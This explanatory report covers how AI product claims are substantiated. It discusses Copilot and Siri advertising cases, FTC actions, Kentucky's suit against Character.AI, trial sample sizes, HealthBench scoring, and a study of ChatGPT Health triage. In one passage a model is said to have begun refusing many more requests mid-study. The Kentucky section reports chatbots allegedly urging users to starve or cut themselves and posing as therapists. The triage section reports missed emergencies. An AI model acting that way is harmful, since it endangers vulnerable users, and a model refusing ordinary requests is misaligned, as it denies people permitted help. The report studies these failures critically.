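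Microsoft's advertisement for Copilot gave the share of users who "say they are more productive" as 67% over 6 weeks, 70% over 10 weeks and 75% over more than 10 weeks. Microsoft had surveyed 885 people who had used Copilot at work for three to six weeks, seven to ten weeks, or longer. They rated their agreement with statements about its benefits on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The percentages in the advertisement matched the survey results.

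The NAD objected that the survey measured perceived productivity, while the advertisement conveyed actual productivity. People know that Copilot is supposed to make them productive, so their opinion of AI may influence their answers. Microsoft argued that people have to perceive a benefit to keep using a tool, and so to benefit from it. This is a reasonable argument that perception is necessary for the benefit, but it doesn't show that people who perceive a benefit actually get one. Some controlled studies have found that people can misjudge whether a tool has sped them up.

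Microsoft's best defense was arguably that its claim used the word "say", and so literally reported only what users had told a survey. The NAD accepted that users had said it, but held that the word did not overcome the objective nature of a claim with specific percentages and time frames. One can disagree with this, since companies need some way to report survey results and "say" is the ordinary word for it. However, a manager who reads that 75% of users say they are more productive after ten weeks will probably conclude that most of them *are*, especially because the row of rising figures looks like a measurement of improvement over time. The NAD said Microsoft could keep the claim if it disclosed the basis for it.

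The rising figures have other problems, which the NAD did not discuss. The decision describes three groups with different lengths of use, which suggests that Microsoft did not follow the same people from week 6 to week 10. If so, the figures could have risen because dissatisfied people stopped using Copilot. Suppose 100 people start using it and 67 feel more productive. If 11 of the other 33 stop, then 67 of the remaining 89, or 75%, feel more productive, although nobody has changed their mind. The increase could also be due to chance. If the three groups were equal in size, the difference between 67% and 70% would have a margin of error of more than 7 percentage points. The difference between 67% and 75% would only just exceed its margin of error.

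Microsoft replied that it was pleased the NAD had recognized the "robust and objective evidence" for its claims about what Copilot can do. It disagreed with the conclusions about its phrasing and implied claims but agreed to follow the recommendations. The NAD found support only for claims about capability. Microsoft had demonstrated that Copilot can summarize a document, which is easy to show on a screen, but had not convinced the NAD that Copilot helps people get more work done.

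### Features that did not exist yet

At a developer event in June 2024 and in later advertising, Apple promoted a new version of its voice assistant, Siri, that would draw on personal information. MacRumors' *Siri Settlement Approved* (2026) describes one example, in which someone asks Siri about their mother's flight and their lunch plans, and it finds the answers in their email and messages. The features were not ready when Apple's new iPhones went on sale that fall, and in March 2025 Apple delayed them. Buyers sued the same month. They accused the company of promoting AI capabilities that "did not exist at the time", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Apple agrees to $250 mln settlement over AI Siri claims* (2026). The National Advertising Division (NAD) also concluded that Apple falsely suggested the new Siri was "available now".

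The mismatch here was clear without a study because buyers had no product to test. Fleischaker lists such premature availability claims among the recurring problems the NAD sees in AI advertising, and advises companies to distinguish what a product does from what they hope it will do. NAD decisions don't have the force of law, but she notes that regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers do refer to them.

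Apple agreed in May 2026 to pay $250 million without admitting wrongdoing. *Judge Grants Preliminary OK To $250M Settlement For Apple's Misleading AI Claims* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that a federal judge gave preliminary approval on July 17, overruling objectors who argued that some buyers deserved more. According to *What is the Apple Siri settlement?* (Lake, 2026), people who bought an eligible iPhone between June 10, 2024, and March 29, 2025, have until December 21 to file a claim. The baseline payment is $25 per phone, but it can rise to $95 if few people file. Nobody will be paid before the final hearing on February 24, 2027. Apple announced the revamped assistant, now called Siri AI, in June 2026.

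The plaintiffs' experts estimated that buyers overpaid by $61.06 per phone. This figure reflects what the advertised features were worth to people choosing a phone, and is weak evidence of how much the features would have benefited them. Lake cites a calculation by the newsletter TidBITS that about 37 million devices are eligible. If both figures are right, buyers overpaid by roughly $2.3 billion in total, and the settlement covers about 11% of that. The lawyers still expect people who file to receive the full $61.06 or more, because so many others won't file.

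### The FTC after Rytr

Many of the FTC's recent AI cases involve claims made to businesses, which receive the same protection as individual consumers. Fleischaker also reports that the agency has revived a doctrine called "means and instrumentalities", which it uses to charge companies that supply other businesses with deceptive marketing materials to use on customers. In Senate testimony in April 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson argued that such cases help innovation because they target companies that undermine it through deception.

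On December 22, 2025, the FTC set aside an earlier order against Rytr, which sells AI writing tools, including one that drafted testimonials and reviews. The FTC had alleged in September 2024 that this tool generated false and deceptive reviews, and the resulting consent order banned Rytr from offering such a service, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. In setting the order aside, the Commission concluded that the facts in its complaint did not amount to a violation of the FTC Act and that the order burdened innovation without benefiting consumers. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) quotes the Commission's view that the law does not allow it to condemn a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner".

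The complaint about Rytr's tool concerned what customers could do with it, such as write convincing fake reviews, and the tool might do that exactly as advertised. The withdrawal therefore does not necessarily mean that the FTC is retreating from policing AI advertising. According to the law firm Wiggin and Dana, the FTC said at the time that it would keep pursuing companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do. But the list of cases does depend heavily on who is in charge. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review all of its final orders, and Inside Privacy describes the Rytr decision as the first result. The orders against Workado, IntelliVision and accessiBe appear to remain in force.

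### Kentucky's suit over Character.AI

Character.AI lets people chat with AI characters, many modeled on fictional ones, and has more than 20 million monthly users. On January 8, 2026, Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued the company and its founders. Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls the suit the first state action against an AI chatbot. The state says the company marketed its product as "harmless chatbots for interactive entertainment", as the television station WDRB reports, and assured parents that it was safe and age-appropriate for minors. Kentucky alleges that the chatbots exposed children to sexual content and encouraged suicide and self-harm, and that some called themselves therapists or doctors.

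Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) lists five counts, which cover misleading safety claims, the collection of children's data, and unjust enrichment. The state wants a permanent injunction, the company's profits from the alleged conduct, and $2,000 for each willful violation.

Much of the evidence consists of conversations. Kentucky had blacked out many details in January, but it filed an unredacted complaint in October. Horwitz (2026) describes that complaint for Reuters in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*. In the transcripts, which the state dates to 2025, one chatbot urged a user who felt bad about their appearance to starve themselves, and another encouraged someone considering self-injury to go through with it. Horwitz notes that it is unclear how these chats came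 about. Kentucky says at least some of the users were children, but the filing does not give every user's age.

A handful of transcripts can't establish how often a product with 20 million users gives harmful responses, but a few genuine cases of serious harm would be enough to contradict a claim that its chatbots are harmless. How the chats came about still matters a lot. A chatbot that encourages a distressed teenager to hurt herself is plainly not harmless, but the same response would be weaker evidence about what ordinary users encounter if an investigator had spent hours coaxing it out.

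In November 2025, after at least some of these chats, the company stopped letting users under 18 in the United States have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. A spokesperson told the Kentucky Lantern, in *Kentucky attorney general's lawsuit says AI company 'preys' on youth* (2026), that user safety is the company's "highest priority" and that this restriction went much further than the law requires. The state says a child can get around it by entering a false birthday, according to The Record's *Kentucky sues Character.AI, alleging it harms children and violates data law*. A fair test of the safety claim today would have to examine the restricted version, including how easily children get past the age check.

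No court appears to have ruled on the allegations, and the company may soon have a different owner. It filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026 (Character.AI, *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). Two days later, 40 attorneys general asked for protections for children and consumers in any sale. They worried that a buyer could reverse the restrictions on minors, which the company had adopted voluntarily (Illinois Attorney General, *ATTORNEY GENERAL RAOUL SEEKS CONSUMER PROTECTIONS IN CHARACTER.AI BANKRUPTCY*, 2026). An investment vehicle called Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the platform with a bid worth more than $32 million, and Character.AI's announcement describes the buyer as committed to upholding its safety standards (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). A Delaware court scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8 to decide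 whether the sale goes through (Faisal, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, 2026).

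## Turning a claim into a test it could fail

In several of these cases, the company had evidence of some kind, but it fitted a different claim from the one in the advertisement. A company can avoid this by deciding what would count as evidence before it writes the advertisement. The procedure has six steps:

1. List the express and implied claims, and split up those that need separate tests.
2. Fix the system version, population, comparator, outcome and period.
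3. Set the smallest effect that would count as a benefit.
4. State which result would refute the claim.
5. Choose a design that could produce that result.
6. Run the test, and report every group and every outcome in the plan.

A regulator or a hospital buyer can apply the same steps to someone else's advertisement. Suppose a company wants to advertise that "our assistant helps adults choose the right level of care". The level of care is the kind of help someone needs, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance.

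### Writing the claim down

Deciding what counts as a claim takes some judgment. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a project that used software to extract 178 candidate claims from developers' statements. Three researchers read them all and, by majority vote, kept 56 as safety claims. The paper calls a claim "prompt-testable" if someone could gather evidence about it by sending messages to the model and observing the responses. The claim about levels of care is not prompt-testable because it concerns what people decide after they read the response.

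Readers will probably take the slogan to mean that the assistant helps more than whatever they use now, that it works when they describe symptoms in their own words, and that it won't talk them out of going to hospital when they need to. Reynolds advises splitting composite claims like this one. He also says a claim about consequences isn't ready for a confirmatory test if nobody can observe those consequences. If the company can't find out what people did after closing the app, it can test which level of care they chose, but not yet whether they received it.

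The company might then write down the following plan.

| Part | Decision |
|---|---|
| System | Version 4.2 of the free app, with the instructions and safeguards that customers get |
| Population | Adults in the UK, including people who rarely use chatbots |
| Comparator | Whatever people would normally use at home |
| Outcome | Share of people who choose the same level of care, out of five, as a panel of doctors |
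| Period | One decision, made in one sitting |
| Smallest effect that counts | 3 percentage points, or one more right decision for every 33 users |
| Refuted if | The whole 95% confidence interval is below 3 points |

The comparator is harder to define than it looks. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience of running trials of AI assistance, who pointed out that AI tools add to the technology people already use instead of replacing one earlier tool. What people "normally use at home" may now include another chatbot, or a search engine that puts an AI summary at the top of its results. If the company bans these from the comparison group, it is testing whether its assistant beats having no AI, which is an easier claim and perhaps not the one readers have in mind.

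The company also has to defend its choice of 3 points. A free app that takes a minute to use could justify a lower threshold than one with a monthly fee. The company should choose the threshold before it has any data, because afterwards almost any positive number will look worthwhile to the people who built the app. Reynolds would have the company name a fallback claim at the same time. Here that could be "explains the kinds of care available", which physicians could check by reading the app's replies.

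### How many people the test needs

To plan the trial, the company needs to estimate how often people choose correctly without its assistant. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical cases and asked them to choose among five levels of care. Overall, 43.0% of the answers were correct. Most participants had help from a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), but they did not do significantly better or worse than the comparison group, so 43% is a reasonable starting point. The company expects its assistant to raise this to 50%.

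The usual formula for comparing two proportions, p₁ and p₂, gives n, the number of people in each arm of the trial:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value of z₁ is 1.96 for 5% significance, which means that an assistant with no effect would still produce a "significant" difference in one trial out of 20. The value of z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, which is a four in five chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. For the company's claim:

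n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.43 × 0.57 + 0.50 × 0.50] / 0.07² ≈ 790

So the test needs about 790 people with the assistant and 790 without it. *Statistical primer*, an introduction to these calculations, uses a slightly different formula that gives 796, but the difference hardly matters because the 43% is itself a guess.

The size of the expected improvement matters much more because the formula squares it. As *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* notes, halving the expected effect quadruples the required sample size. If the assistant really improves decisions by 3.5 points, the company needs about 3,200 people per arm.

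A trial with 790 people per arm can distinguish a 7-point improvement from zero, but the company has already said that effects below 3 points are too small to count. If the trial finds exactly 7 points, the confidence interval will run from about 2 to 12, which includes some of those effects. To have an 80% chance of getting the whole interval above 3 points, the company needs about 2,400 people per arm. Refuting the claim takes even more people. If the assistant has no effect, a trial with 2,400 per arm will put the whole interval below 3 points only a little more than half the time, and will otherwise be inconclusive. Raising the chance of refuting the claim to 80% takes about 4,300 per arm. Companies have little reason to pay for those extra participants, so anyone reading about a "failed" or "successful" trial should check whether it was large enough to have shown the opposite.

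*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.5%, rather than 5%, for new claims about what AI causes, because early studies in a young field set precedents and researchers have many ways to analyze their data. This would raise the basic sample size from 790 to about 1,350 people per group. The guidelines allow a looser threshold for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group.

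Many existing studies are far smaller. Those that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. A trial with 55 people in each arm would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 43% only if the improvement were at least about 26 percentage points. Studies that measure time or a test score can often use fewer people, because these measures carry more information than a right or wrong answer. The sample-size guide gives 63 people per group for detecting a difference of half a standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary).

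### Rare outcomes and rare errors

Suppose the company wants to show instead that its assistant prevents serious harm, and that without it, 2.0% of people are hospitalized within a month because they waited too long to seek care. If the assistant reduces this to 1.5%, the company needs about 10,800 people per arm to detect the difference. If it reduces the rate to 1.8%, the company needs about 73,000 per arm, although preventing one in ten of these hospital stays would be a considerable achievement for a free app. Most people in such a trial would not have been hospitalized even without the assistant, so they add little information about whether it prevents hospital stays.

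These numbers assume that the company assigns individuals to each arm. If it assigns whole clinics, it needs more people, because patients at the same clinic tend to resemble each other. The standard correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per clinic and ρ measures how similar they are, from 0 to 1. With 200 patients per clinic and a ρ of only 0.01, the correction is about 3, so 10,800 people per arm become about 32,000. Even large deployments can fall short of this. For example, a trial of an AI tool in Kenyan clinics lacked the statistical power to settle a question of this kind. The company could instead measure a more common outcome, such as choosing the right level of care, but it would then have to show that better choices lead to fewer hospital stays.

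Claims about very low error rates need a different calculation. If a system makes errors at a rate p, the chance of finding none in n outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Once this chance falls to 5%, an error-free sample rules out an error rate of p or higher at 95% confidence. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n ≈ 3/p for small p, which statisticians call the rule of three. Pieces would therefore have needed about 300,000 error-free summaries to support its claim of less than one error in 100,000.

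A good product can easily fail this test. If the true error rate is one in 200,000, half the advertised rate, the 300,000 outputs will contain at least one error 78% of the time. The company could plan a larger test that allows one error, which takes about 474,000 outputs. The rule also assumes that reviewers catch every error in a random sample of real outputs. If they catch only half and find none in 300,000 outputs, the result supports only a claim of at most two errors in 100,000.

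To claim that the assistant misses fewer than one emergency in 100, the company has to check about 300 emergencies and find no misses. Conversations about colds don't count toward that sample, however many the company checks.

### "Works for everyone"

If the company advertises that its assistant "works for everyone", an average improvement is not enough. Suppose it tests five adult age bands separately, and all five have to pass. With 790 people per arm in each band, or about 7,900 in total, each test has 80% power to detect a 7-point improvement in decisions. But if the assistant does improve decisions by 7 points in every band, the chance that all five tests detect it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the company would fail to support a true claim about two times out of three.

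To have an 80% chance of passing all five tests, it needs about 96% power in each band. That takes about 1,360 people per arm per band, or 13,600 in total. It doesn't need a stricter significance threshold to account for running five tests, because it must pass all of them and each extra test makes that harder.

The opposite is true if the company runs five tests and advertises whichever one succeeds. If the assistant does nothing, the chance of at least one significant difference in five independent tests is about 23%. In an example from the FTC's *Health Products Compliance Guidance*, a drink relieves arthritis no better than a placebo, but the seller then searches the data and finds a benefit in a small subgroup with the mildest symptoms. The FTC regards this as a reason to study people with mild arthritis, but not as reliable evidence that the drink helps them.

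Companies sometimes check instead whether the effect *differs* between groups. The guidelines for AI trials recommend this analysis, called an interaction test, for finding out who benefits more. They also warn that it needs about four times as many people as a test of the overall effect. An interaction test alone can't support the claim "works for everyone", because an assistant that does nothing for anyone also has the same effect in every group.

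Even if every age band passes, the assistant will mislead some individuals. A company could still support the claim that people in each of the five age bands made better decisions on average. It could also report each band's result and confidence interval, so that a 75-year-old can see the figure for people over 70.

### "As good as a nurse"

Suppose the company next wants to claim that its assistant is as good as a nurse's telephone line. In a trial with 100 people per arm, 60% of those who call the nurse choose the right level of care, compared with 54% of those who use the assistant. The difference is not statistically significant, so the company announces that the two are equally good.

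The 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from about 20 points worse to 8 points better. If people choose correctly 43% of the time on their own, the result is compatible with the assistant not helping. Small trials often find "no significant difference" between two things that differ a lot, which makes them attractive to a company that wants to claim the two are equal.

The company should instead set a non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall that would still count as "no worse". With a margin of 5 points, it can make the claim only if the whole confidence interval lies above −5. If the assistant and the nurse are equally good, the trial needs about 1,500 people per arm for an 80% chance of meeting that standard. Halving the margin to 2.5 points raises the number to about 6,000 per arm.

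The company might want a wide margin to save money, but the margin has to be much smaller than the comparator's benefit, and the company has to justify it before the trial. In this example, the nurse's line improves decisions by only 17 points, so with a margin of 17 points the assistant could be useless and still count as "no worse".

A carelessly run trial also makes this kind of claim more likely to pass. If half the people in the assistant group call the nurse anyway, the two groups will get similar results even if the assistant is no good.

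In Bean and colleagues' trial, choice of care did not differ significantly between people with and without a chatbot, based on 600 answers per arm. Each comparison had a margin of error of roughly 6 points, so the trial makes a large benefit unlikely but can't rule out a modest benefit or a modest harm. For the same reason, the company can't support its implied claim that its assistant won't talk people out of going to hospital just by finding no significant increase in missed emergencies. It has to say how large an increase it would accept, and then rule out anything larger.

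### Committing to the plan

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan that names the main outcome and the analysis before collecting data. Without it, a company that measures enough things will find a favorable result to advertise. In one FTC example, a brain stimulation device is tested on eight measures of depression, and one shows an improvement. If the eight measures were independent, a device with no effect would produce at least one significant difference about a third of the time. In another example, a juice company commissions two studies, changes the measured outcome after seeing the first, and advertises only the favorable second one. If both plans were in a public registry, anyone could notice the change and ask about the first study.

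*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers name a single primary outcome, or a combined outcome whose weights they justify in advance. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which consolidates recommendations for evaluating AI, also includes preregistration and says it is likely to suit tests of AI agents.

Researchers can change a preregistered plan if they disclose the change. Bean and colleagues had planned to recruit exactly 300 people per arm, each giving two answers. When technical failures left some participants without replies from the chatbot, the researchers had to replace 98 people and switched to collecting 600 answers per arm, with at most two from each person. They disclosed this, and also that they had added the tests without human participants after registering the plan. Readers can therefore judge whether these changes could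 have affected the result, though it is hard to see how they would have favored one side.

Independent scoring matters because the company's own doctors may be generous to the assistant if they decide which level of care was right after reading its advice. In Bean and colleagues' trial, three doctors had to agree on the right level of care for each case. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, separately listed the medical conditions that might explain the symptoms. When graders judge free text, the guidelines for AI trials recommend hiding which group each answer came from, shuffling the answers, and measuring how well the graders agree.

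Participants will still know whether they are using a chatbot. Those who expect AI to be clever may try harder or trust it more. Paskov and colleagues say researchers have to choose whether to treat such effects as a distortion to minimize or as part of how people normally use AI. An advertisement for the assistant concerns normal use, so the company has less reason to worry about these effects, although enthusiasm for a new product may fade.

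The guidelines also provide a template for reporting results, and treat a claim that doesn't fit it as a sign of overreach. For the assistant, a completed template might read: among UK adults judging written cases, access to version 4.2 of the assistant increased correct choices of care by 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4 to 10), compared with their usual sources, in a single session. This is too long for a slogan, but the company could print it under a shorter one. It also makes clear that participants judged written cases, not their own symptoms, such as chest pain. To test decisions about real symptoms, the company would have to recruit people who are ill.

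### When the evidence expires

Suppose the trial succeeds, and a month later the company replaces the model. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) argues that an old result remains evidence about the system researchers tested, and that its age alone doesn't show how misleading it has become for a newer one. Its example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks on which OpenAI reported 33.2% for GPT-4o and 74.9% for GPT-5, although the test conditions also differed. GPT-4o is one of the three models in Bean and colleagues' trial, so their results provide little direct evidence about the accuracy of today's chatbots. Their observation that people often leave out important symptoms may stay relevant longer, because it partly concerns how people behave.

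A newer model is not always better for a particular use. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* found that later groups of models scored higher on average, but scores varied so much within each group that release date did not reliably predict clinical performance. It suggests that hospitals consider freezing the version they use and testing again before they upgrade.

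Outsiders may not even know that a model has changed. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) repeatedly tested whether language models favored elite education when judging business pitches. The preference appeared in all 16 runs, across five providers and 13 months, so some findings survive updates. But one model's pattern of effects changed within a year while its name stayed the same. The audit found that no provider was obliged to tell auditors about such changes, and that the models' responses included no notice of them.

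A model can also change during a trial. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that the same model had begun refusing many more requests while the team was preparing its study. Companies testing their own products can prevent this by keeping the version fixed for the trial. Or they can allow updates and measure the effect of using the product over, say, three months, which is closer to what a subscriber buys. Both the plan and the advertisement would then need to describe it that way.

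*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, proposes a register that links each claim to the exact configuration behind its evidence, including the model, instructions, tools and data sources. Each entry has a review date and can have an expiry date. When something changes, the response depends on how much the evidence relied on it. The company might only record a change to the assistant's logo, but ask someone to review a new source of medical information, and repeat the trial after replacing the model or rewriting the instructions about emergencies.

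The comparator can go out of date too. Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, when AI summaries in search results were in limited use. If people's usual sources have improved since then, an unchanged assistant may now offer a smaller benefit than it did in the trial.

### Products that change every month

Companies may object that nobody can run a randomized trial for every monthly update, and they are partly right. Researchers can rerun a benchmark on a new model overnight, but they have to recruit new people for a new trial, as one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained.

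However, the trial can be faster and cheaper than the objection implies. Bean and colleagues collected all their data in under eight weeks and paid each participant £2.25. Their paper came out more than a year later, in 2026, but a company can use its own results without waiting for a journal. At £2.25 each, paying the 4,800 participants in the assistant's larger trial would cost about £11,000. Doctors, researchers and software would cost more than that, and a trial with real patients would cost far more. But a company that can afford a national advertising campaign can probably afford the version with written cases.

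A company can also use its updates as experiments. Companies often release a new version to some users before others, and one of the interviewed researchers called this an inexpensive opportunity that few companies use. If the company chooses the early users at random, it can check whether the new version is worse than the old one by more than a set margin. With a margin of 1 percentage point, this takes about 39,000 users for each version, which a popular app could easily find. The company would still need a way to learn whether the users' decisions were right.

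Small losses can add up under this approach. If each update is allowed to be 1 point worse than the last, seven updates could eliminate the assistant's 7-point benefit without any of them failing. The company would have to repeat the original comparison, perhaps once a year or whenever it replaces the model.

The cost of testing is one of the six factors in US advertising law, but the FTC says in its health guidance that a company can't advertise without evidence just because testing is expensive. The FTC generally expects randomized trials for claims about health benefits. According to NutraIngredients-USA's *FTC 'clarifies' claims substantiation of Health Products Compliance Guidance* (2023), the agency later said that not all health claims require that level of support.

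The objection is strongest for rare outcomes. No company will recruit 146,000 people every month to find out whether its latest version still prevents one in ten avoidable hospital stays. But a company needs that trial only if it wants to advertise that result. It can release the new version without the claim, or claim instead that it "explains the kinds of care available", which is much cheaper to check after each update.

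## Benchmarks, written cases and simulated users

Before recruiting people for a trial, a company can test its system on prewritten questions and cases. OpenAI supports its health claims mainly with such tests, and the most widely reported criticism of ChatGPT Health is also based on one.

### How HealthBench turns replies into a score

HealthBench is a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. Each conversation stops after a message from a member of the public or a clinician, and the model being tested writes the reply. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI produced the conversations by generating text and by having people look for models' weaknesses. The conversations are not records of real patients.

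OpenAI worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, with more than 48,000 criteria in total. Each criterion is worth points, which are negative for things a reply should not do. Another language model, the grader, checks the reply against each criterion. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, which documents an independent version of the test, illustrates the scoring with a woman with diabetes who is afraid of insulin injections.

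| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains why doctors prescribe insulin | 5 |
| Gives instructions for monitoring safety | 7 |
| Addresses her fear of needles | 6 |
| Tells her to consult her healthcare provider about doses | 4 |
| Makes up clinical information | −8 |
| Gives an overly technical explanation | −2 |

The score is the points earned divided by the positive points available, here 22. A reply that ignores her fear and is too technical earns 14 points, or 64%. A reply that does everything else right but makes up a clinical fact also earns 14 points, although it is probably more dangerous. Such differences are even harder to see in the benchmark's overall score, which is the average across conversations. Only 482 of the 5,000 conversations are about emergency referrals. If a model's score on those fell by 10 percentage points while its score on the rest rose by 2, its overall score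 would still go up.

Long replies have an advantage because they have more chances to meet a criterion, and 39% of the criteria concern completeness. OpenAI's later HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases from clinicians' conversations, comes with a correction for this. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical model, applies the same kind of correction to the hardest HealthBench conversations:

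adjusted score = s − 0.0000784 × (ℓ − 2,000)

Here s is the original score, from 0 to 1, and ℓ is the length of the reply in characters. KMed-31B's replies average about 4,100 characters, so they lose about 16 points out of 100. That leaves the model at 25, compared with 41 for GPT‑5.6 Sol, whose replies average 1,700 characters. Reversing the correction using those average lengths puts KMed-31B ahead, by about 42 to 39. A longer reply might suit someone preparing for an appointment, but probably not someone with chest pain.

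Results also depend on the grader, which OpenAI checked by having physicians judge whether replies met certain criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed nearly 61,000 of these judgments in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* and found that physicians disagreed with each other in 22.5% of cases, and in 25.8% for criteria about emergency referrals. The grader agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed among themselves. This suggests that the grader is reasonably reliable, but the physicians' disagreement makes it less clear that each reply has a correct score. Missing context in a conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect, so better-written cases might help a little.

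Physicians who wrote replies without AI scored only 13% on HealthBench. They may give worse advice than chatbots, but the rubric also rewards completeness, which suits a chatbot better than a busy doctor. On HealthBench Professional, physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0 and its underlying model, GPT‑5.4, scored 48.1 alone, so the rest of the deployed system added about 11 points.

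The testing software can change what a score means. *MDIA* (2026), a paper about a diagnostic system, reports that OpenAI's reference code for HealthBench Professional sends the model only the user's last message, although 22% of cases include a follow-up. A model may then lose points for not using context it never received. The paper also notes that a company that sells models may have a conflict of interest when it publishes the benchmark.

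OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) reports a more direct comparison, in which a panel of physicians rated replies from GPT‑5.5 Instant higher than replies written by other physicians. The panel also found that the model missed warning signs or needed referrals less often. This is good evidence for a claim about output quality, but neither this comparison nor HealthBench includes a patient who reads the reply and decides what to do.

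### A review of 445 benchmarks

HealthBench's problems are common. Andrew Bean, who also led the UK trial of chatbots and levels of care, and 28 other reviewers studied the construct validity of AI benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025). They searched the proceedings of six leading conferences up to 2024 and examined 445 papers that introduced a benchmark for language models.

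About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Just over half of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, so readers of most papers can't tell whether a model that scores 2 points higher is actually better.

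Many benchmarks reuse material from human exams or older benchmarks, which can introduce subtle problems. The review gives the example of a math exam that students take without calculators. The exam uses small numbers to keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score is weak evidence of how well it handles larger ones. Written medical cases may have a similar problem, because their writers tend to include the facts a doctor would need.

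The review makes eight recommendations. The right-hand column applies them to an invented benchmark of advice about urgent symptoms.

| Recommendation | For advice about urgent symptoms |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | Say how missed emergencies compare with needless visits |
| Measure only that | Check that models don't lose points over formatting |
| Choose representative tasks | Sample the symptoms people really ask about |
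| Acknowledge the limits of reused material | Say which cases come from medical exams |
| Prepare for contamination | Keep some cases private, in case models trained on the public ones |
| Compare models statistically | Report confidence intervals |
| Analyze the errors | Look for what the missed emergencies have in common |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | Explain why a higher score should mean better advice |

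The review covers only conference papers, so it omits HealthBench and many other benchmarks that companies publish themselves. HealthBench does well on some of these points, since OpenAI checked its grader against physicians. It does worse on representativeness because OpenAI chose conversations partly for their difficulty. A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean ChatGPT answers 60% of ordinary health questions well.

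### Sixty written cases for ChatGPT Health

Two days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, began testing its advice about how urgently patients need care. They used the product's website instead of an API. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) describes 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions. One version included measurements such as lab results, and the other gave only symptoms and history.

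The team sent each of these 60 cases in 16 variations. They changed the patient's race and gender, added obstacles such as a lack of insurance, and included remarks that might sway the answer, such as someone playing down the symptoms. Half of the 960 responses concerned cases with a single correct answer. Three physicians had used medical guidelines to decide whether each patient should stay home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department immediately.

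In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, or 52%, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Doctors call this under-triage, meaning advice to seek less urgent care than a patient needs. ChatGPT Health also recommended a doctor's visit in 65% of responses about conditions that people could safely monitor at home.

ChatGPT Health under-triaged a severe asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, in 5 of 32. These 64 responses, covering only two conditions, were the basis for typical press reports such as Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026). One of the study's referees also pointed out that 960 responses are not really 960 separate tests if most of the variations barely affect the answer.

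During peer review, Ramaswamy and colleagues added cases of stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended emergency care in all 128 responses to these cases. Its under-triage rate for emergencies was 52% with the original two conditions and 17% with all six. Neither figure is an estimate of how many real emergencies it would miss, because the conditions weren't a random sample of users' emergencies.

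The team also tested seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, and a banner for a suicide crisis line appeared in 41 of 224 responses. In one scenario where the person had identified a method, the banner appeared all 16 times when the message contained only symptoms and history, and never when it also contained lab results and vital signs. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) quotes the senior author, Girish Nadkarni, calling the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk". That goes somewhat beyond the data, because the banner appeared in 17% of responses when the person had identified a method and 20% when they had not, and both figures depend heavily on one scenario. But the alerts were clearly inconsistent, which is a serious fault in a feature meant for people in danger.

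### What the answer format changed

An OpenAI spokesperson told Medical Economics that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, because the product can ask follow-up questions over several messages. The study's prompt required the chatbot to answer with a single letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask for clarification. When referees raised a similar point, Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that their cases were complete and well organized, so the chatbot was unlikely to perform better with real users. That isn't certain, because real users leave things out but can also answer the chatbot's questions.

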